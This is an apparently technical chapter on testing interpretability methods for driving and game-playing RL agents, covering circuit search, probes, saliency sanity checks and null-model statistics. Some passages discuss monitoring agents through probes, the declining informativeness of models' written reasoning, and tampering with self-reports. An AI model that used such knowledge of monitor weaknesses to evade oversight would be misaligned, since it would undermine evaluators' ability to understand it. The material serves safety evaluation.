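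LIME and SHAP remain fast on much larger networks, but they don't guarantee that the inputs they select determine the agent's actions. Bassan and colleagues had both methods select as many inputs as the exact explanation contained, then checked whether those inputs guaranteed the actions. Often they did not, even for a single step, and the results became much worse over longer runs. This is a strict test because neither method is designed to provide such a guarantee. Still, evaluators should not tell readers that the inputs with the highest SHAP scores "determined" the action.

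### Why reverse-engineering takes so many hours

To explain the network's internal workings, researchers often look for a circuit, a small group of neurons that produces a particular behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit that reproduces the network's answer on its own for one input is NP-complete. Finding one that works on every input is harder, and they also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation. A search may therefore find a circuit that matches the highway agent in all the test scenes but fails elsewhere.

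An easier version of the problem is to find a circuit that reproduces the answer and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A program can remove neurons one by one until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic methods succeed partly because they solve this easier problem. They suggest this also explains why the methods' circuits are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

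For the highway agents, such a search takes little computation. With two equal hidden layers, the small network would have about 600 hidden units and the large one about 6,300. Removing them one at a time takes roughly ten times as many runs for the large network, and each run takes 100 times as much computation, so the total grows about a thousandfold. The search would still take less than a second for one decision. Understanding what the units do takes far longer. If a person needed ten minutes for each unit, the small network would take 100 hours and the large one over 1,000, not counting the time needed to study the connections between units.

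Ten minutes may be optimistic because, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a label based on a few examples can easily be wrong. People also have to guess what a group of neurons does, design an experiment to test the guess, and often start again when the guess is wrong. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a whole network.

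*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most complete studies of a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's three recurrent layers contain roughly 330,000 weights, a figure calculated from the paper's description. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 represented paths that the agent or a box would take. They could not label 21 of the others.

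They then tested the labels. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's next move in 88.1% of attempts. After the researchers strengthened the weights that extend a path from one square to the next, the agent could solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

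The 2025 study provides much better evidence than a plausible story about a few neurons, but it built on years of work. Other researchers introduced the network design in 2019. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the agent's plan improves when the agent has more time to compute, and another group had already located the plan with probes before the 2025 study. The design also helped because the network applies the same weights at every square, so people could inspect 96 channels laid out like the board instead of thousands of separate units. The highway agent's dense layers have no such layout.

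To probe a chess network for a concept such as "checkmate available", someone has to define the concept and produce labelled positions. A program can label checkmates automatically, but for a vaguer concept, such as an unsafe merge in traffic, people may have to label thousands of scenes. These labels don't depend on the network, so evaluators can reuse them for a larger one. Work spent inspecting neurons is much harder to reuse, because another network may store the same information in different units.

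### What automation has achieved

Automation has reduced this work at several points. For the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels automatically by measuring how well each one predicted later moves, and confirmed their main findings on four more networks with the same design. They could repeat the search with little effort because they had already worked out by hand what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from networks with billions of parameters.

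Researchers have also automated the search for circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to prune GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, until only the part needed for a behaviour remained. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found faithful circuits for seven new ones. These circuits included specific components that earlier studies had identified. The main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks is the number of possible cuts, which the researchers currently reduce by filtering them before the search.

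An automatic search can also find a different circuit when the examples change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which one method's circuits changed markedly after researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. An evaluator could run the equivalent test on the highway agent by collecting two separate sets of merging scenes, running the search on each, and comparing the circuits. If the circuits share few neurons, a description of one does not reliably explain how the agent merges.

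Circuits can be much harder to find in a large agent that performs a realistic task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model with 7 billion parameters that operates live websites. In 32.6% of its actions, the model tried to use something not in the list of available actions, such as a nonexistent search box.

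A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one faulty and one valid action, it scored the faulty one as more likely to be an error about 80% of the time. Pushing the model's activations along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions faulty. Much of this effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Changing the components that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of the errors, and existing sparse autoencoders revealed no interpretable features behind the errors.

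The researchers could therefore detect the failure and often prevent it, but they could only partly explain it. A warning signal may be enough to monitor an agent in use, but an evaluator who wants to know when the failure will return needs the explanation. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. Evaluators of language-model agents cannot rely on written reasoning instead, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve and solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

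### Training an agent to report its own state

Roy and colleagues tried to avoid the inspection work by training the agent to describe itself. The agent never receives an ordinary decoder's report, and feeding the report back as an input is not enough, because its memory already contains the same information and it can ignore the report.

Their method, causal self-talk, makes the report necessary. During training, the researchers sometimes reset the agent's memory to an earlier state but leave the latest report in place. If $m$ is the memory, $x$ the observation and $z$ the report, the normal update and the update after a reset are:

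$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t) \qquad\qquad m'_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_{t'}), \quad t' < t$$

After a reset, the agent can recover what it has forgotten only from the report. The researchers tried three training goals: earning reward after the reset, acting as the agent would have acted without the reset, and reconstructing the lost memory.

The test environment for the method was a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained a duck with a made-up name, such as "dax", and the agent had to find the duck it was told to collect. Between trials, the names had a 10% chance of being shuffled and otherwise stayed in the same rooms, so the agent had to remember where they were and notice changes. The agent's report gave its estimate of which room each name was in.

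To test whether the agent used its reports, the researchers replaced them with a message that gave a random room as the requested duck's location, and recorded where the agent went. With an ordinary decoder, the message could not affect the agent. The agent followed the message only slightly more often than chance when reports were fed back without memory resets, and much more often under all three versions of causal self-talk. The results were weaker when the reports were sentences instead of room labels. With sentences, the version trained on reward worked best, and the version trained to reconstruct memory either disrupted learning or had little effect on whether the agent used its reports.

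The interference was otherwise modest in this experiment, where all the agents earned similarly high rewards. But the reward-trained version needs extra simulated experience, because the agent must keep acting after each reset. The report also becomes a permanent input, so a wrong report can cause a wrong action. An evaluator would have to test the agent in this form from the beginning and make sure nobody could tamper with the reports in the car.

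The method should scale well in human hours and report length, because nobody inspects neurons and the designers decide what the report contains. Roy and colleagues argue for this but did not measure it across network sizes. They used one agent design and one simple task. They also always reset the memory to the start of the episode, so the report had to contain everything that mattered. Four room labels were enough for their duck task, but a task involving traffic would need far more.

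The highway agent has no memory to reset. It observes only vehicles ahead, so a car disappears from its observation once overtaken. A version with memory could keep track of that car and report whether it was still alongside. Evaluators could insert the false report "right lane clear" in the simulator and see whether the agent moved right. They would learn only about beliefs that the designers had chosen to include, so a report without an entry for parked cars would not reveal that the agent fails to recognise them.

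### Testing a method at several sizes

To find out how a method scales, an evaluator should run it on at least three sizes of agent. Any two results fit a straight line, so only a third can show that costs are rising faster than expected or that accuracy has suddenly dropped. For the highway agent, a network with 1 million parameters would fill the gap between the existing two. The test could go as follows:

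1. Train several agents of each size, because two agents of the same size can also differ. Include some with a known unsafe habit.
2. Train a second set of larger networks to copy the small agent's actions. If the explanation gets worse for these copies, the cause is the size of the network, because the behaviour has hardly changed. If it gets worse only for the independently trained agents, they may have learned more complicated behaviour.
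3. Fix the inputs, the test states and the maximum length of the explanation.
4. Record computing time, human hours, length, faithfulness and reader accuracy. Human hours should include failed attempts and the time spent adjusting the method for each size.
5. Repeat the test with more vehicles in the observation and the same number of parameters, since a change in the inputs may matter more.

Fixing the description's length matters because poor scaling can otherwise go unnoticed. A method can stay faithful by producing a description too long to read, or stay short by leaving out situations that are hard to describe. The evaluator can rerun the test without the length limit to see how much longer a faithful description would have to be. More features or higher feature scores in larger networks don't count as success, because such scores can rise with size even in random networks.

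Suppose the test gives these made-up averages:

| Measure | 100,000 parameters | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Human hours | 20 | 45 | 100 |
| Length with no limit | 12 rules | 30 rules | 75 rules |
| Agreement in dangerous states, 12 rules | 92% | 88% | 71% |
| Readers who pick the safer agent, 12 rules | 80% | 77% | 61% |

If a cost $C$ grows as a power of the number of parameters $P$, the evaluator can calculate the exponent from any two sizes:

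$$b = \frac{\log(C_2/C_1)}{\log(P_2/P_1)}$$

Computing time has an exponent of 1, so it grows in proportion to the network. Human hours have an exponent of about 0.35, so a network ten times larger takes a little over twice as many hours. A developer could fairly call both increases manageable. But agreement in dangerous states fell by 4 points at the first increase in size and by 17 at the second, and readers of the largest agent's explanation did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If the evaluator had tested only the first two sizes, they would probably have approved the method for the large agent.

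## Comparing explanations of trained and untrained agents

A scaling test can show that a method's output stays short and accurate as the network grows. But some methods produce sensible-looking output for any network, even one that has learned nothing. If an evaluator gets nearly the same explanation for the trained highway agent and its untrained copy, the explanation isn't evidence of anything the trained agent learned. It must come from something the two networks share, such as their architecture or the observations, or from the method itself.

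### Randomising a network layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this argument into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noticed that several kinds of saliency map for image classifiers looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. But someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted could easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

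Their main test works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones, make a new map of the same image, and compare it with the original.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compare again, and continue until the whole network is random.

In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

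Simple gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most alter the output, changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after many layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once.

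The outline survived because these two methods multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit on a black background are zero, so they score zero whatever the network's weights, and the digit shows up even if the sensitivities are noise. The highway agent would have the same problem if its simulator represented an absent vehicle as five zeros. The absent vehicle would score zero for any network, and a reader might think the agent had learned to ignore it.

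Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although these networks had learned no real connection between digits and labels. Reinforcement-learning agents have no labels to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent is probably an agent trained on rewards unrelated to its actions.

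### The test on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) applied the layer-by-layer test to reinforcement learning. They compared five black-box methods, which alter parts of the input image and record how the agent's output changes.

| Method | How it alters the image | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers one square patch at a time | Change in the Q-value of the chosen action |
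| Noise Sensitivity | Blurs one circle at a time | Combined change in the Q-values of all actions |
| RISE | Hides random areas, using many different masks | Average Q-value of the chosen action when a pixel is visible |
| LIME | Hides groups of similar neighbouring pixels in many combinations | Weight of each group in a simple model fitted to the results |
| SARFA | Blurs or covers one circle at a time | Change that is specific to the chosen action |

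The researchers trained one agent for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers randomised the network from the output layer downwards and compared each new map with the original. They scored the similarity of the maps' pixel rankings, local structure and edge directions. Pairs of randomly generated maps averaged below 0.04 on all three scores. The researchers also reversed the sign of each new map and kept the higher similarity, so that a change of sign alone didn't count as a difference.

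Most of the methods passed, with maps that changed about as much as those of the best methods in earlier studies. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, a popular method designed for reinforcement learning. Randomising the output layer changed its maps relatively little, which is a serious fault because that layer converts the network's internal features into Q-values and so determines the action.

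Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Changing the formula made a large one. If $I$ is the original image and $I'$ the altered one, the original method scores an area by adding up squared changes over all actions:

$$S_{\text{original}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(q(I,a) - q(I',a)\big)^2$$

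The repaired version uses only the chosen action $a^*$, as Occlusion Sensitivity does:

$$S_{\text{repaired}} = q(I,a^*) - q(I',a^*)$$

Huber and colleagues think that the original formula measures a general disturbance in the output rather than a change in the decision. Suppose that blurring one car changes the hidden units just below the output layer much more than blurring another does. Almost any output weights, trained or random, will turn the bigger disturbance into a bigger total change in Q-values, so the first car gets the higher score. But the Q-value of a single action may go up, go down or stay the same, depending on that action's weights.

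LIME did well on two similarity scores and badly on the one based on edges. It divides an image into the same groups of pixels for every network, so the borders between groups stay in place even if the importance assigned to each group changes completely. The researchers therefore attribute the poor result to the edge-based score, not to LIME. An evaluator using only that score would have rejected LIME for the wrong reason.

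The experiment covered only agents that take images as input. Huber and colleagues expect the problem with the Noise Sensitivity formula to also affect agents with other inputs and a fixed set of actions, which would include the highway agent.

### Objections to the test and later repairs

Many researchers took Guided Backpropagation's very poor result in the original test as a reason to avoid the method. Later work has cast doubt on that conclusion, though not on the basic argument.

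Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the right explanation may sometimes be the same for a trained and an untrained network. If an image contains only one digit, a good saliency map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a map of a random network may reasonably do so too. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the ordinary gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

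For the highway agent, this comparison requires carefully chosen test states. If the road is empty except for a lorry ahead, any explanation can include little besides the lorry. A scene with five vehicles, only one of which should affect the decision, can reveal a difference between the explanations of the trained and untrained agents.

A more technical objection is that the randomisation test may favour noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that unrelated random maps get almost the best possible result on a common similarity score, because the score depends on how much two maps vary together. Gradient maps of deep networks may therefore pass partly because they are often noisy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes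 gradients noisier, which would exaggerate the change in the maps. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the areas that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the network's output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat three gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test.

Their other objection is that randomising from the output layer downwards leaves much of the network unchanged. The lower layers are still trained, and their strongly active units tend to dominate the random layers above. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and makes a positive contribution to a randomly weighted unit above, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making a bigger one. Skip connections have a similar effect, since they carry signals past the randomised layer. In such cases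 the network's output may barely change, and a faithful explanation shouldn't change much either. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check, not as a way to rank methods.

Two years later, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published two repaired versions. One reduces noise by averaging each explanation over 50 slightly altered copies of the input, and randomises the network from the input side upwards. The other avoids similarity scores and partly randomised networks altogether. It measures how complex the explanation is before and after full randomisation:

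$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the explanation of the trained network, $\hat{e}$ is the explanation of the random one, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. A random network should give a less informative explanation, so the result should be positive.

Both versions were generally more reliable than the original, but none of the three scored above 0.74 out of 1 in any setting. The rankings also changed a lot. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods under the complexity test, and random scores, which should always rank last, sometimes ranked higher. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's explanations changed at least somewhat after randomisation, so by their reading all the methods pass the yes-or-no check, including the one that Adebayo and colleagues judged to have failed. Whether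 a method passes therefore depends on how much change the tester requires, and evaluators should set that threshold before they see the results.

Researchers still use the test, usually as one check among several. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image classifier left one method's maps almost identical to the originals, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. A result that extreme is worth investigating even though the lower layers were left intact. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, especially now that people who design explanation methods know about it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), published within a year of the original paper, altered an existing method so that its maps changed much more under randomisation.

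### A hypothesis test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a standard statistical test to decide whether the difference between explanations is large enough. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain activity that predicted emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks make similar mistakes, and that researchers should routinely test these methods on networks known to have learned nothing.

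The evaluator first chooses a statistic $T$, a number that is higher when the explanation fits the network better. Next, the evaluator runs the method on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$, then runs the whole method again on $B$ randomised networks to get the null scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value depends on how many of the null scores reach the observed one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{1 + B}$$

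Suppose the method copies the highway agent into a small decision tree. The statistic is how much better the tree predicts the agent's actions than a guess that always names the agent's most common action. The tree is right in 94% of the test states and the guess in 80%, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is 14 percentage points. The evaluator then makes 99 networks with random weights, fits a new tree to each, and finds that three of them score 14 points or more:

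$$p = \frac{1 + 3}{1 + 99} = 0.04$$

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would rank this high at most 4% of the time. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tree's score is evidence that the trained agent differs from untrained networks.

The 1s in the formula count the trained network as one of the draws, so the lowest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.01 with 99 untrained networks and about 0.048 with 20. With only one untrained network, the lowest is 0.5, so the comparison can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold however different the explanations look.

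Running an automatic method 99 more times, on random networks, may take only some extra computing. But if people do part of the work and each network takes 20 hours, the 99 random networks would take nearly 2,000 hours. A quicker check is to give analysts one trained and four untrained networks without saying which is which. The lowest possible p-value is then 0.2, so this check could expose a bad method but not provide strong evidence for a good one.

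The evaluator must also correct for the number of claims tested, which the salmon experiment did not do. If an explanation scores all 25 of the highway agent's inputs and the evaluator tests each score at the 0.05 level, about one will pass by chance even if the agent has learned nothing. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 25, which gives 0.002. The test needs at least 499 random networks to produce a p-value that low.

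The choice of statistic can determine the result. If the evaluator had used the tree's plain accuracy, many untrained networks might have scored higher than the trained one, because a tree can easily copy a network that turns left in almost every state. The trained agent would then have failed the test because its actions vary more between states.

A low p-value doesn't show that a difference is large. In this made-up example, two methods get the same p-value from 99 random networks. Scores are in percentage points above guessing.

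| | Average random network | Standard deviation | Trained network | p | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 1 | 14 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Method B | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.01 | 40 |

Both trained scores are four standard deviations above the random average, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't separate the methods either. But random networks get most of the trained score under method A and less than half of it under method B. Evaluators should therefore report the difference between the trained score and the random average along with the p-value. In the *Dead Salmons* paper's examples, which use probes, some scores far above chance were much less impressive when compared with those of random networks.

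A test result also applies only to the network tested. To draw a conclusion about the explanation method, the evaluator has to repeat the test on several trained agents.

### Choosing what to compare with

A network with fresh random weights is the most obvious null model, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others and notes that they are used to answer different questions. The table lists those most relevant to the highway agent and adds a version that keeps the size of the trained weights.

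| Compare the trained network with | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with fresh initial weights | Does the explanation depend on training at all? | Training may also have made the weights larger, and a method may detect only that |
| Networks with the trained weights shuffled within each layer | Does it depend on how training arranged the weights, and not just on their size? | The shuffled network may behave unlike any network that training could produce |
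| Partly randomised networks | Which layers does it depend on? | The remaining layers still carry trained features |
| Early checkpoints | Did the thing it describes appear only as the agent became skilled? | Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other |

The size of the weights affects any method that reports raw numbers. When a car is alongside, the trained highway agent's Q-values differ by as much as 18, while an untrained network's might differ by a few hundredths. Average state importance, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, would therefore distinguish the two networks. But it would do so even if training had only made the outputs bigger and taught the agent nothing about traffic. Shuffling the trained weights keeps their size but destroys their arrangement, so a method can't pass the test by detecting size alone. Another solution is to compare only how each network ranks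 the states.

Early checkpoints are useful because an agent can learn something harmless first and something dangerous later. In Rachum and colleagues' highway simulator, the agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and only later to speed up and accept more crashes. An explanation might easily distinguish the final agent from an untrained network but be the same for the cautious checkpoint and the fast one, missing the change that matters most to a safety evaluator.

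*STACHE* (2025) compares explanations for an agent that drives a simulated taxi, using its action in one fixed state before training, halfway through and at the end. The untrained network drove north, while the other two correctly picked up a passenger, and the explanations changed markedly along with the action. This comparison helps illustrate how the policy developed, but it is not a statistical test, and adding more checkpoints from the same run wouldn't make it one. Checkpoints saved close together are nearly identical networks, so counting them as independent samples would give a meaningless p-value.

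A demanding alternative is to compare the agent with networks trained for a different purpose. *PhysSAE* (2026) does this for networks trained to solve equations from physics. It compares each network in the main set with 20 null networks, five untrained and 15 trained on other equations, and counts a score as a success only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the null scores. For the highway agent, the comparison networks could be agents rewarded for staying in the right-hand lane or for following another car. If an explanation is the same for all of them, it describes what any agent learns on this road and is little help in evaluating the one up for approval.

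*PhysSAE* also rejected a comparison that was too easy to pass, in which the values of each physical quantity are shuffled among the points where it was measured. Real quantities vary smoothly from point to point and shuffled ones don't, so every smooth quantity passed. Shuffling the time order of a recorded drive would create the same problem, because consecutive moments on a road are alike whoever is driving.

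### When the two agents visit different states

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so trained and untrained agents encounter different situations, whereas trained and untrained image classifiers can receive the same images. For example, the trained highway agent might spend most of its time overtaking on open road, while the untrained copy drifts into the left lane and soon crashes. Recordings of the two agents will look very different, and so will any summaries of those recordings.

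The comparison is much too easy to pass if each agent is explained using recordings of its own driving. For example, a method that ignores the network and picks ten clips at random from the recordings would show smooth driving for the trained agent and crashes for the untrained one, so it would seem to have detected what training achieved. The difference disappears if both networks get the same recordings. In this invented example, a similarity of 1 means that the summaries of the trained and untrained networks are identical.

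| Recordings | Clips picked at random | Clips picked by Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own drives | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One fixed set of drives | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Random selection from the fixed set with the same random numbers gives exactly the same clips for both networks. The other method uses each network's Q-values in the same states, so any difference can come only from the networks.

The comparison should therefore start with one fixed set of states, as in the Atari experiment and as behaviour measures already require. A mixture of states from trained agents, untrained agents and deliberately difficult scenes would be better than states from the trained agent's drives alone, which may contain few dangerous situations. Some methods need adapting to work with a fixed set. The arrows in a policy graph show what happens next, so testers would have to place the car in each state, let each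 network choose an action, and run the simulator for one step. For a written summary, testers could give the language model the same list of situations with each network's chosen action.

Testers should then repeat the comparison on each agent's own drives, because the finished summary will normally describe those. They should use the same number of steps for each agent, since otherwise an untrained agent that crashes after 20 steps will supply far less material. If a method passes on the agents' own drives but fails on the fixed states, its summaries may still accurately record what happened, but anyone could have learned that by watching the drives, and the method has added nothing about how the network decides.

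An untrained network also differs from an agent that acts at random. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) treats an untrained policy network as a fixed function that always gives the same action in the same state, and examines how this shapes the data an agent collects. Such a network might turn left in every state, whereas an agent that picks among three actions at random would take the same action ten times in a row only about once in 20,000 attempts. The difference is smaller for networks that output probabilities, because an untrained one may give every action roughly the same chance.

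*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) uses recordings of a randomly acting agent as a baseline when inferring an agent's strategy. This baseline helps show which patterns are unlikely to arise by chance, but not whether the method would also find a "strategy" in an untrained network. The SySLLM experiment with a random agent has the same limitation.

### Why passing does not show faithfulness

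An explanation can depend on the trained weights and still be wrong about them. In an extreme case, a method could use the weights only to seed a random-number generator that produces 25 scores for the highway agent's inputs. Any change to the weights would change every score, so the method would do very well on a test that checks whether explanations of trained and untrained agents differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such scores, therefore treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

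The Atari experiment includes a realistic example of methods that passed the randomisation test but did badly on another. Besides randomising the weights, Huber and colleagues started from a completely altered image and uncovered the pixels that each map ranked highest, a few at a time. A faithful map should quickly restore the agent's original output. In one version, the researchers filled the hidden areas with random values and measured the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the average one. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, randomly generated maps beat every method, including those that had passed the randomisation test. Some methods did much better after the researchers changed how the maps altered the image, so the result depends on details of both the method and the test.

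The *Dead Salmons* test would catch the random-number trick, because its statistic measures how well the explanation fits and not just whether it changes. But the paper calls ruling out such artefacts "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In its small example, a signal travels along two paths, either of which is enough to produce the output. An explanation that mentions only one of the paths reproduces the output perfectly, whichever path it mentions.

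The highway agent might contain two groups of units that each detect a car alongside, and either group alone can stop the agent from moving left. A method that finds only the first group could fit the trained agent far better than any of the 99 random networks, giving a p-value of 0.01. But its explanation would wrongly predict that the agent will swerve into the car if testers switch that group off, when the second group would keep the agent in its lane.

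## Testing probes and sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Probes and sparse autoencoders often give similar results for trained and untrained networks. The results should be very different, because both methods read a network's internal activations, which depend on its weights. In experiments with language models, the difference seemed to shrink as the networks grew, so a method could pass this check on the small highway agent and fail it on the large one.

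### How a probe reads a concept

To build a probe, someone chooses a concept, such as "car alongside on the left", and labels scenes by whether it is present. The evaluator runs the network on each scene $i$ and records the activations $O_i$ of one hidden layer, about 300 numbers in the small highway agent. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds them up, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1:

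$$L(O_i) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot O_i + b)$$

The network itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$, to bring its output close to the label $P_i$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. In their work on small chess boards, Hammersborg and Strümke minimised the squared error plus a penalty that pushes the probe to rely on few activations:

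$$\sum_i \big(L(O_i) - P_i\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\big)$$

They used 500,000 positions for each concept, half of them with the concept, and kept 20% aside for scoring. Guessing would be right half the time, so they rescaled the accuracy to make guessing score 0 and a perfect probe score 1:

$$A_c = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{P}_i = P_i\big] - 1$$

Here $\hat{P}_i$ is 1 if the probe's output is above 0.5. (The printed formula, presumably by mistake, subtracts the labels from the predictions, which would give a perfect probe a score of −1.) An accuracy of 92% becomes a score of 0.84. The correction for chance works only if the labels are balanced. If a car is alongside in 5% of scenes, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time and scores 0.90.

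### Why an accurate probe may not show learning

A network can't add information to its input, so the highway agent's network can represent a car alongside only if its 25 input numbers contain that information. Random weights mix these numbers together but usually preserve enough information for a probe to recover them.

A random layer can even make a concept easier for a probe to detect. For example, a car is alongside if it is neither far ahead nor far behind, and a probe on the raw inputs can't express this because it only computes a weighted sum. Each hidden unit's response to the inputs bends at a different point, so a probe can combine many units to approximate the concept. More units allow a better approximation, so the large untrained agent, with over 3,000 units per layer, may score higher than the small one although neither has learned anything.

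These made-up results for the small highway agent show how to separate the contributions:

| Probe | Correct answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| On the trained network | 92% | 0.84 |
| On an untrained network | 80% | 0.60 |
| On the 25 raw inputs | 72% | 0.44 |
| On the trained network, with random labels | 50% | 0 |

The trained network outperforms the raw inputs by 0.40, but random mixing accounts for 0.16 of that, so only the remaining 0.24 is evidence of training.

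Training a probe on random labels checks for a different problem, one in the probe or its data. A probe with 3,000 weights can fit almost any labels for 3,000 scenes, so its score on the scenes it trained on means little. Scoring it on other scenes solves this only if they differ enough from the training scenes. Consecutive moments of a drive are nearly identical, so if the training and test sets contain moments from the same drive, the probe can do well by recognising the drive. To expose this, testers should give each whole drive one random label, because labelling each moment separately would miss the problem.

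Testing a probe on random labels can't show how much of its score comes from information already in the input. In Hammersborg and Strümke's experiments, probes trained on random labels scored about 0 in every layer, as they should, yet probes could detect two real concepts in the 6×6 chess agent before it was trained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three comparisons between probes on a trained language model and probes on 100 randomised copies. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. They easily beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the probes on the randomised copies at any layer. When probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

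In the third comparison, probes on a model with 160 million parameters estimated the locations of places from their names. The model's trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. In this case, the probes found something that the later layers had learned, although most of the score came from the embeddings.

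### Chess concepts over the course of training

Another test compares checkpoints of the same network, which keeps the input the same while the network learns. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, suits this test well because it learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) fitted sparse probes at every block of the network and at many checkpoints, from random weights to the end of training. The probes became much better at predicting many concepts at about the same early point, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way.

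Many concepts were also easier to read from the network's activations than from its input. Random mixing could explain that, but not a score that rises during training. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only later. They caution that all these results are correlations and don't show that the network uses the concepts.

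Other researchers couldn't check the work directly because DeepMind had not released the network. In 2023, Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the probing on Leela Chess Zero, an open project in which volunteers' computers generate the training games. They probed models with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero, testing 20 blocks at 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, with random labels as a ninth test. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's. The network learned to represent check first, and threats to either side's queen soon afterwards.

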